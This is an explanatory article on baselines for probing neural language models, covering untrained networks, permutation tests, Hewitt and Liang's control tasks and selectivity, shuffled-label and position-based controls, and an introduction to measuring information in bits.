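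To test the explanation, the researchers trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, such as the one two places back, from the current word's vector. They used about 1,000 words of medium frequency as possible answers. The untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained one.

This shows that a probe on the untrained LSTM has access to the neighbouring words. The tagging probe's collapse with fewer labels would be expected if it relied on those words, but neither result proves that it did. Neighbouring words are harder to identify from the trained networks than from the untrained one, yet tagging probes are more accurate on them, so the trained networks' advantage cannot come simply from preserving the words more faithfully.

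Whether training seems to have helped can depend on the number of labels. With all the labels, an LSTM trained to reproduce a million sentences scored 92.4 on part of speech, 1.4 points below the untrained network. With 1 per cent of the labels, it scored 81.4, 6.9 points above the untrained network. A comparison with an untrained network is therefore much more informative if the researcher repeats it with different amounts of labelled data.

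Untrained networks can also check claims about where a network stores information. Earlier work found that probes predict part of speech more accurately from the first layer of a translation network than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in the untrained LSTM, which scored 93.7 at the first layer and 90.5 at the second in one of its two random versions. The pattern may therefore come from stacking LSTM layers and have little to do with where training puts grammatical information.

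### Choosing what to randomise

In Zhang and Bowman's baseline, everything was random. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, and the choice determines what the comparison can show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing in research on how AI models work, recommends several such alternatives. Each of them answers a different question:

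| What is random | What stays as trained | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Nothing | Did training raise the score at all? |
| All blocks above the embeddings | The word vectors | Did the blocks learn anything useful beyond the word vectors? |
| One block | All the other weights | Does this block's learned computation add anything? |
| A rotation of the activations | All weights | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |

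If a trained network beats one whose weights are all random, the whole difference could come from its trained word vectors. Randomising only the weights above the word vectors removes that possibility. Conneau and colleagues did this with their untrained LSTM, which used word vectors trained elsewhere, and Hewitt and Liang did it when they compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained counterpart. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also keeps ELMo's trained word vectors and replaces all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them.

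*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) applies both versions to two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, using grammatical properties of words as labels. Probes on the random networks clearly beat the majority baseline but did far worse than probes on the trained models, whether or not the word vectors were random. So in these models, the trained blocks contribute much that word vectors alone do not.

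Giving new random weights to a single block tests a narrower claim, such as "block 8 identifies the subject of the sentence". The result is easiest to interpret when the probe is placed directly after that block. The skip connection preserves everything the earlier blocks produced, so a drop in accuracy there means that the block's learned output had made the property easier to predict. A drop several blocks later is harder to interpret, because the later blocks now receive inputs unlike any they had in training and may fail for that reason alone.

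A rotation multiplies every representation h by the same random orthogonal matrix Q. This mixes up the individual numbers but preserves all distances and angles. It cannot lower the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because weights w on h make the same predictions as weights Qw on Qh. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights doesn't change this, since w and Qw have the same length. A rotation is therefore useless as a baseline for whether a property is predictable.

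Rotating the representations is useful when the claim is about individual neurons, for example that a handful of them encode part of speech. A probe limited to a few neurons should get worse after a rotation if the information really is concentrated in them. There is some evidence that it often isn't. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, found that a probe needs only 4 to 10 directions in BERT's representations to come within five points of its best part-of-speech accuracy. But when they restricted the probe to individual neurons, it needed more than half of the 768. They removed neurons one at a time, so a smaller set that works may exist.

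Two other comparisons are easy to confuse with an untrained network. *Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of the BERT-like model RoBERTa, includes a baseline with no network, which gives each word one random vector and trains a linear classifier on them. This measures how well a classifier can score by memorising individual words. The study also probes RoBERTa at successive points during its training. A partly trained network is much more similar to the finished one than a random network is, so this can show when the score rises, which a single comparison with random weights cannot.

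The other comparison keeps the trained network but shuffles the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for 13 language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, including Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b. The probes distinguished three states of the retrieved evidence with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, their average accuracy was 0.332, almost exactly chance. The drop rules out certain mistakes, such as test examples leaking into the training data, and shows that the activations are really related to the labels. But an untrained network would probably pass this check too, because its activations also depend on the text. Shuffling the labels therefore can't show that any of the models learned to assess evidence.

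### The untrained score also depends on the probe

Untrained networks have no typical score, even for a single task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports part-of-speech accuracies for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and for a copy with random weights. The paper compares two ordinary probes with a method that prompts the model itself to produce the label:

| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Difference |
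|---|---|---|---|
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 47.9 | 46.1 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 50.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 81.1 |

Prompting and the MLP have almost the same accuracy on the trained model, but the difference from the random model is 35 points larger for prompting. The paper takes prompting's score of 13.1 on the random model, barely above the majority baseline, as a sign that prompting itself learns little about the task. That is an advantage if the concern is that the probe might learn the task itself. But prompting relies on a network that can respond to prompts, and a random one can't. The 81.1-point difference between the trained and random models therefore includes the loss of that general ability, which makes it a poor measure of how much GPT-2 learned about parts of speech.

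A probe may also train badly on random activations. Hernandez and Andreas probed an untrained BERT for part of speech and got an accuracy of 0.72 at the first layer, compared with 0.84 for the trained one. When the probe had to find the word each word grammatically depends on, its accuracy rose from 0.60 at the embeddings to 0.81 at layer 8 in the trained network, but fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the untrained one. They conclude that the untrained network encodes much less linguistic information.

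That is probably right, but some of the gap that Hernandez and Andreas measured may come from the way the probe trained. On a task that required only memorising an arbitrary tag for each word, their probe scored about 0.14 on the untrained network, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 on the trained one. This is odd because an untrained embedding layer still gives each word or piece of a word its own vector, and Zhang and Bowman's probes could memorise vectors like these well enough to match the lookup table. Before trusting a low score on an untrained network, researchers should check that the probe can at least identify the words.

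### Testing against many random networks

A single untrained network might score unusually high or low by chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) proposes a formal test against many untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons. The paper reports a similar effect in BERT with random weights, where individual features of the activations appear to correlate with the sentiment of film reviews.

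A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those weak correlations. It wouldn't help with a probe that really does beat chance on a random network. For such cases the paper changes the comparison itself. The researcher draws B random versions of the network, trains a probe on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be just one more random draw, and each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest. If B is 20 and the trained network beats all 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the lowest p possible with B at 20, however large the gap in accuracy. If one random network equals or beats the trained one, p is 2/21, or 0.095, which is not significant.

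With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and p stays below 0.05 even if four of them outperform the trained network. Testing several layers can require more random networks. BERT has 12 layers plus its embeddings, so testing them all takes 13 comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 13, which gives about 0.0038, and reaching that takes at least 259 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer random networks because it requires only one test.

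The paper applies its test to three probing tasks.

The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment as positive or negative. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But no layer did significantly better than 100 networks with random weights, though the later layers came closer to significance. Those results are from the revised version of the paper. The first version used 20 random networks and also found no significant difference.

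A likely reason is that sentiment often depends on single words, such as "awful" or "superb". An average of random word vectors still contains some information about each word, and a probe can use it to learn which words go with which label.

When probes predicted part of speech on 500 sentences of news text, accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only these were significantly better than the random networks. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's results. With a similar number of labelled sentences, their trained language model was 19 points ahead of the untrained LSTM. The two studies used different architectures, probes and texts, any of which could explain the discrepancy. The finding that BERT's early layers are no better than random ones should probably not be generalised to other set-ups.

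The third task, predicting the locations of places, comes from a well-known claim that language models represent geography. The researchers ran place names through the small language model Pythia-160m, averaged the activations over each name and used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from the averages. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression explains. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average location, and 1 is perfect.

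Here they randomised only the blocks and kept the trained embeddings, from which a probe already reached an R² of about 0.45. (The first version of the paper gives 0.12, apparently by mistake, since it then describes a decrease to 0.38.) Passing the embeddings through random blocks gradually lowered R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. R² was somewhat higher with the trained blocks, and the difference was clearly significant by the final layers.

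So the trained blocks contribute to the geographical information, but much of it is available without them. The experiment doesn't show where that part comes from. Training may have given the pieces of place names vectors that reflect geography. The regression may also have learned that places with "San" in their names tend to be in the Americas, which it could do with random vectors. Repeating the experiment with random embeddings as well would help to separate the two explanations.

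The paper reports a Z of about 25 for the final layers. Z is the trained network's score minus the random networks' average score, divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. It is a useful addition to p because it has no fixed limit. But if the random networks all score nearly the same, Z can be very large even when the trained network's difference from their average is small, so readers need that difference as well. For instance, if the random networks' R² had a standard deviation of 0.005, a Z of 25 would be a difference of 0.125.

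### When a trained network only matches an untrained one

BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, since the probe beat guessing by a wide margin. The random networks' activations contain it too, so this particular score is not evidence of learning. The revised *Dead Salmons* paper also warns against concluding from such a match that the information is absent.

Training can improve how a network represents a property even when a probe scores the same on the trained and untrained versions. Zhang and Bowman compared random word vectors with those of a language model trained on a million sentences. When the probe had all the labels, both gave a part-of-speech accuracy of 90.2 per cent. With 1 per cent of the labels, the trained vectors scored 89.0 per cent and the random ones at most 79.5. Training had organised the vectors by part of speech, but a probe with enough examples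 to memorise each word did not need that organisation. Testing the probe on words that never occur in its training data should reveal the same kind of difference.

Training can also remove some of the cues that a probe uses while adding others. Neighbouring words were harder to identify from the trained LSTMs than from the untrained ones, which would tend to lower a probe's accuracy on many tasks. If better grammatical information raised accuracy by the same amount, the trained and untrained networks would score the same even though the trained networks had learned something relevant.

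The test may also miss a real difference because there are too few test sentences. If two networks are equally good, but only one of their two probes is right on a fifth of 1,000 test sentences, their accuracies will typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance. A trained network that is truly one point better than the random ones will therefore often fail to beat enough of them to pass. Using more test sentences reduces this noise, while using more random networks only makes p more precise. Training the probe on fewer sentences, by contrast, may widen the gap between the trained and random networks, as it did for Zhang and Bowman.

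When a trained network clearly beats its untrained counterpart, it is fairly safe to conclude that training raised the score, provided that the probe trained properly on both. It is less clear what training contributed. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* warns that probes on random models may pick up only low-level patterns such as the identity of the words, which makes these models a misleading control. Trained networks differ from untrained ones in many ways besides the property under study, and no baseline is the same representation with only that property removed. In the Pythia experiment, for example, the trained blocks may have learned where places are, or they may have learned only to join the pieces of a name into a recognisable whole, which would make it easier for the regression to learn the locations itself.

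## Control tasks: how much the probe can memorise

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the network. A comparison with an untrained network only partly shows how much, because trained and untrained activations differ in many ways. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed keeping the trained network and changing the labels instead. In what they call a control task, they train the same kind of probe on random labels, which the network can't have learned, and measure its accuracy.

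Hewitt illustrates the worry in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper. A researcher can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody would say that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

### Building a control task

Suppose that a language has only five words and four parts of speech, and that a researcher has trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech. The control task then takes four steps:

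1. Draw a random label for each word in the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang draw from the real tags, in proportion to how often each occurs, so that common tags stay common.
2. Relabel the text, giving every occurrence of a word the label drawn for it, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict the new labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

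The first step might give these labels:

| Word | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| run | noun or verb | determiner |
| ends | verb | noun |
| early | adverb | adverb |

Each draw is independent, so "the" and "dogs" can share a label, and "early" can get its real tag by chance. "Run" is a verb in "The dogs run" and a noun in "The run ends early", but its control label is "determiner" in both. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can learn them only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's label.

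The probe can't memorise control labels for words missing from its training data and can only guess them, which puts a ceiling on its control accuracy. If s is the share of test tokens (individual occurrences of words) whose word appears in the training data, and c is the accuracy of guessing, the ceiling is s + (1 − s)c. For example, if 18 of 20 test tokens are words that appear in the training data and there are four equally likely labels, the ceiling is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5 per cent.

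The real task has no such ceiling, because a probe may tag a new word correctly from its resemblance to familiar ones. With the ceiling at 92.5, a probe that scores 96 on the real task has a selectivity of at least 3.5, however well it memorises. The ceiling also makes selectivity hard to compare between languages. In a language whose words take many endings, more test words will be new to the probe, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity for reasons unrelated to the network.

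### How much a probe on ELMo can memorise

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to test probes that predict 45 part-of-speech tags in English news text from the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags and 71.2 per cent of the control labels right, so its selectivity was 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 per cent of the real tags and 92.8 per cent of the control labels right, so its selectivity was 4.5.

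By accuracy alone, the MLP is marginally the better probe. But it can also memorise arbitrary labels for almost every word, so its extra 0.1 points may have nothing to do with how ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe isn't innocent either, since 71.2 per cent is far more than guessing among 45 labels would achieve. (It need not have memorised 71 per cent of the vocabulary, because a small number of common words make up much of any text.)

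Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise, so it doesn't show how much the probe did memorise on the real task. The linear probe's scores therefore don't show that 71.2 points came from memorisation and 26.0 from ELMo. The probe may have memorised very little to find the real tags, or it may have memorised the usual tags of many words that it could equally well have tagged from context.

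Hewitt and Liang looked for signs that the two probes work differently by training ten of each and comparing their typical mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They hypothesised that the MLP detects separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" and combines them into a tag that ELMo's representation does not itself suggest. They based this on reading through the errors and did not test it further.

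The second property they studied was the dependency edge, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. Here a label is a position in the sentence, so a fixed random label would make no sense across sentences of different lengths. The control task instead randomly assigns each word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, always choose the first word of the sentence, or always choose the last. The simplest probe is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix of learned weights.

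With default settings, the bilinear probe scored 89.0 on the real edges and 82.4 on the control task, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives this selectivity as 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for a probe trained with dropout.) The MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0, a selectivity of −0.7.

A negative selectivity means only that the control task was easier for this probe, not that ELMo's representations contain no grammatical information. This isn't very surprising, since the control task has three simple rules and the real one requires a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The control task is constructed to have the same set of possible answers as the real task, but it isn't necessarily as difficult.

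### Which restrictions make a probe more selective

A low selectivity can be a reason to choose a different probe. Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting theirs, and the table gives some of the results:

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
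| | MLP, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | MLP, small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edge | Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Bilinear, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | MLP, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP, dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | MLP, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The most effective restriction for part of speech was to make the probe narrower. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 lowered its control accuracy by 12 points and its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 similarly forces it to base all its decisions on ten weighted sums of the representation. A narrower probe has less capacity to memorise thousands of unrelated word labels, but evidently still enough to tell 45 parts of speech apart.

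Training on fewer sentences also worked for part of speech, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorise the random ones. For dependency edges, it reduced accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was more useful there, but only at some strengths.

Dropout was the most popular restriction in probing studies at the time. It sets a random share of the numbers to zero during training, so that the probe can't rely on any one of them. It made the linear and bilinear probes more selective but did almost nothing for the MLPs, which were the least selective. Stopping training early was no more reliable. Both methods are meant to narrow the gap between a model's training and test accuracy, and a probe that has memorised labels for words has no such gap, because the same words appear in the test sentences.

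The most selective probe is not always the best choice. On dependency edges, even the MLP with dropout beat every bilinear probe by several points. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo stores some information about sentence structure in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract. In such cases they recommend an MLP, with settings chosen to keep it selective.

### Equal accuracy, different selectivity

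Selectivity can also distinguish between representations on which a probe scores the same. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for a linear probe on part of speech:

| Representation | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
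| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2's accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network's, which is about 8 per cent fewer errors. (With an MLP probe, it is 0.1 points lower.) But its selectivity is 10.8 points higher, because words are harder to identify from its vectors. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe on layer 2 has to make up for this with information the layer gained in training. Someone who compared only the two accuracies might miss this and conclude that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

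The argument is plausible and agrees with Zhang and Bowman's finding that trained networks outperform untrained ones when the probe has few labels to learn from, but it isn't conclusive. A probe on layer 2 can still identify enough words to get 65.2 per cent of the control labels right. Tagging also needs less exact information than the control task, because a probe can tag a word as a verb without identifying which verb it is.

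Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's layer 1 was better than layer 2 for part of speech. Layer 1 leads by 0.6 points on accuracy, but layer 2 leads by 5.4 on selectivity, so layer 1's advantage may come from being closer to the words themselves. Hewitt writes in his blog post that the result is consistent with this explanation, but "it merely reopens the question".

Selectivity can rise when a representation gets worse. It is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so it goes up if the probe gets better at the real task or worse at identifying words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for inflection, meaning grammatical forms such as plural or past tense. From the middle of BERT to its last layer, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.7 to 95.1 per cent, but its selectivity rose from 55.6 to 60.9 points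 because control accuracy fell by more.

### Selectivity in newer language models

Most of the models in Li and Subramani's study are more recent than BERT, with up to eight billion parameters. For each word, the probes predicted its inflection and also its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). The table shows a linear probe's results on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, from the start of the network to its end:

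| Depth | Inflection: real | Control | Selectivity | Lexeme: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 87.1 | 4.1 | 86.4 | 86.7 | −0.3 |
| 25% | 97.1 | 45.5 | 51.6 | 79.4 | 66.2 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 97.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 79.6 | 65.0 | 14.6 |
| 75% | 97.6 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 81.6 | 67.6 | 14.0 |
| 100% | 96.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 11.7 |

At the start of the network, a vector represents little more than the word itself. The probe can predict inflection from it with 91.2 per cent accuracy, but it can predict random labels almost as well. A quarter of the way through the network, selectivity is 47.5 points higher. Only 5.9 of those points come from better predictions of inflection, and the rest come from lower control accuracy. But inflection remains easy to predict even as individual words become much harder to identify, which suggests that the model represents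 inflection in a way that many words share.

Li and Subramani take the low selectivity for lexemes as a sign that the probes' high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But the control task may be a bad fit for this property. A word's form almost always determines its lexeme, so the real task also amounts to memorising one label per word. It differs from the control task mainly in that "walk" and "walked" share a label. We should therefore expect low selectivity even for a model that represents lexemes very well. They also note that the lexeme task has far more possible labels than the inflection task, which could explain part of the gap between the two.

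The advantage of linear probes has held up better since 2019. In most of the models and languages, linear probes were more selective than MLPs, even on lexemes, where the MLPs were often more accurate. In Turkish, however, the MLP was more selective on several models.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) reports that part-of-speech probes on seven multilingual models had positive selectivity at every layer for Swahili, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin, but some selectivities for Igbo were below zero. Aduah and Meyer note that the models had seen little text in Igbo or related languages, and that tagging accuracy for Igbo is generally lower. That probably explains the result, although differences in how often words repeat in each language's data could also affect the scores.

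### Does control accuracy measure the probe or the network?

The most direct challenge to control tasks comes from *Probing via Prompting*, the 2022 study that compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with prompting the model to produce the label. Prompting had scored barely above the majority baseline on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the researchers expected it to do badly on random labels too. Instead it got 74.48 per cent of them right, more than either probe:

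| Method | Real | Control | Selectivity | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting therefore ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity but best by the untrained-network baseline. The paper attributes this disagreement to control tasks. Control accuracy fell for all three methods when GPT-2's weights were random, and for prompting it fell from 74.48 to 7.66. It should not have changed if it depended only on what the probe can memorise.

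This is a good argument against treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone, though Hewitt and Liang don't quite make that mistake. They assume that no network contains the random labels, and they accept that a probe has to identify each word from its vector, which is easier with some vectors than with others. Their comparison of ELMo's layers depends on this difference. Selectivity describes a probe and a representation together, so a researcher comparing probes has to keep the representation fixed.

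With the trained GPT-2 fixed, prompting memorises the most. The "prompt" in this method is a series of 200 vectors, rather than words, that the researchers trained on the labelled examples. It works through the whole of GPT-2 to produce an answer, so it has plenty of room to memorise. Its failure on the random model is weak evidence about how much it can memorise, because there it has no working language model to steer.

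Low accuracy on a control task can mean either that the probe is bad at memorising or that the words are hard to identify, and the accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Control functions, a later alternative, simplify the representation instead of randomising the labels. They avoid some of this ambiguity, although the two methods are nearly equivalent.

### Random labels for words and random labels for examples

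Many recent papers use the term "control task" differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for instance, describes it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring every occurrence of a word to get the same label. Dropping this requirement changes what the control measures.

If each example gets its own random label, nothing the probe learns in training helps it predict the test labels. Even a probe powerful enough to memorise every training example should score at chance on the test set, so this control can't measure how much a probe can memorise.

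*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, assigns each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and retrains the probe. It cites Hewitt and Liang and presents the result as evidence that probe capacity doesn't explain the real scores. But the study tests its probes on held-out questions, so even a huge probe should get about 25 per cent of the random answers right. The selectivity it reports is therefore little more than the margin over chance. For one model, a probe accuracy of 66.0 per cent gives a margin of about 41 points, which is respectable but isn't evidence about memorisation.

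Shuffling the labels of individual examples is still a useful test for leakage, which can happen, for example, if the researcher chose which activations to probe using all of the data, including the test labels.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used shuffled labels in this way in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, which studies whether a language model can tell when someone has altered its activations. They showed OLMo 3, an open model, nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them. They then trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. The nine answers were equally common, so chance accuracy is 11.1 per cent.

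They did this at several points in the model's training, including before it began. On the untrained models, with an added vector twice as long as a typical activation vector, the probe's accuracy was 30.5 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version and 27.6 per cent for the 7-billion one. With shuffled labels it was 10.1 and 11.6 per cent, close to chance. The scores with the real labels therefore don't come from a flaw that would lift any set of labels above chance. They don't show learning either, because the models were untrained.

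In a related check in the same study, Rubin and colleagues assigned each prompt a "target" sentence but did not alter any activations, so there was nothing for the probe to detect. The probe scored near chance on the untrained models. On the trained model, it got 77 of 540 prompts right (14.3 per cent), compared with about 60 expected by chance. A score that high would occur by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. They looked for the cause but did not find it, and decided not to draw conclusions from that part of the experiment about how training changes the signal.

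The way a researcher shuffles the labels determines which mistakes the control can detect. If some sentences appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can score well on the real task by memorising them. Giving both copies of a sentence the same shuffled label would expose this, because memorisation would then raise the control score above chance. If each copy gets its own shuffled label, the control score stays at chance and the duplicates go unnoticed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels but tests against the real ones. That checks whether the probe's accuracy depends on the true link between labels and activations, but it would also miss duplicates.

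A control is also useful when chance accuracy is much higher than it looks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task, such as naming an object's colour. A probe's answer counted as correct if the right word was among its ten best guesses, and the colour task had only about eight colours. A probe could therefore do very well by learning the list of colours and ignoring the object. On one Llama model, the MLP probe scored 82.4 per cent, while its control scored 88.2. The same thing happened on all six models.

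Without the control, the researchers would have reported six successes. They argue that the activations contain no recoverable information about the object's colour, even though the function vectors can often make the models name it. That the probe only matched its control is weak evidence for this, because allowing ten guesses when there are only eight colours would hide most differences between a good probe and a useless one.

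### Properties that do not belong to single words

A word-level control task gives each word a fixed random label, so it needs words that recur. Many studies of current models probe for properties of whole sentences or texts, which hardly ever occur twice, so a probe could almost never reuse a label it had memorised. Aduah and Meyer give this as their reason for not using a control task when they probed for the topics of news articles. They compared the probes with an untrained LSTM instead. For names, which may be several words long, they saw no obvious way to assign the labels, so they used untrained copies of the seven models.

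The method also stops working when a researcher keeps the test words out of the training data, as Conneau and colleagues did with the main verbs in their tense task. The ceiling then drops to chance, and selectivity is again just the margin over guessing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which follows how Pythia models learn various properties of words, reports an extreme case. Its control probes could not predict labels for new words, and on properties such as how strongly two neighbouring words are associated, selectivity was higher than the real score. This can happen only if the control scores are negative, which is possible with a measure like R².

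In the same study, selectivity was negative for two properties that depend on sentence structure, including the distance between a word and the word it depends on. The study's explanation is that a word's identity is very easy to read from the Pythia models' vectors, so random labels attached to words are easier to predict than the real ones. As with ELMo's dependency edges, negative selectivity here is not evidence that the models lack the information.

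*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, argues that word-level control tasks don't apply to its experiments because a probe can't get the count from the word's identity. This is true as long as the test words are not in the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe can memorise the count for each word, since "banana" always has three a's.

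### Controls built around position

When a control task fits an experiment poorly, it is better to work out what the probe could be memorising in that experiment and assign the random labels to that. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this for probes on reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model writes before its answer. They took the activations at each token of the chain and copied them, one at a time, into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. If the model then gave the right answer, they labelled the activations "recovering", and otherwise "failed". A linear probe had to predict the label from the activations alone.

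They did this on 25 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The average AUROC was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. But earlier work had shown that activations from early in a chain are more likely to recover the answer. A probe might therefore do well by estimating an activation's position in the chain, without detecting anything about whether the model has solved the problem.

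Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this. The origin control gives every position in the chain a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang do for every word. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. If a third of the activations at the tenth token are labelled "recovering", a third still are after shuffling, but which ones is random. A probe can then do no better than to learn the share of "recovering" labels at each position.

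| | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can read position to some extent. The within-position control is more relevant because it measures how much position helps with the real labels, which is not very much. On a task about true and false expressions, for example, the probe on Llama scored about 0.61 on the origin control, about 0.51 on the within-position control and 0.71 on the real task. It could recognise positions, but this was almost no help with the real task.

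The real probe beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models. The smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real probe was barely above chance and scored slightly below the origin control. The researchers chose the strength of the probe's weight penalty to suit the real labels and used the same strength for the controls, which may have slightly inflated the real probes' margins.

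The within-position control also works when a probe trained on one task is tested on another, unlike the origin control, whose random labels for one task are unrelated to those for the next. Probes trained on the real labels had an average AUROC of 0.663 on other tasks for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, while the within-position controls scored 0.518 and 0.507. So some of what the probes learned about recovering activations applies to other tasks, and position explains very little of it.

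*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for small models that track something as they read a sequence, such as whether they have seen an odd or even number of ones. Every position in a sequence has a label, and the control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves how common each label is at each position. On a task with permutations of three objects, always guessing the most likely label for each position scores 17.71 per cent, and the control probes averaged between 17.47 and 17.88 per cent. The real probes scored at least 93.83 per cent, so knowing the position can account for only a small part of their accuracy.

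The same idea could improve control tasks for words. Hewitt and Liang's random labels measure whether a probe can memorise words, much as the origin control measures whether it can recognise positions. Shuffling the real tags among the occurrences of each word would measure how much memorising helps with the real task. A probe could then do no better than a lookup table that gives each word its usual tag. For English parts of speech, that is a much tougher standard than random labels, since the usual tag is right about 90 per cent of the time.

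A control of this kind rules out only the cue it was designed to test. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes read the activations at individual tokens, and a token that states an intermediate result may be more likely to recover the answer than a comma, regardless of its position in the chain. Shuffling the labels among occurrences of the same token would show how much of the remaining margin comes from token identity.

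## Measuring information instead of accuracy

Control tasks and untrained networks give researchers baselines for a probe's accuracy. From 2020 onwards, several groups instead measured, in bits, how much a representation reduces uncertainty about a property.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a label when they know only how common each label is. If the label z takes each of its values with probability p(z), its entropy is

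H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer. If one label covers 90 per cent of the data, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the label is rarely a surprise.

Conditional entropy, H(z | h), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who also has the representation h. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

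I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

It is zero if the representation gives no clue about the label, and equal to H(z) if the representation always settles it.

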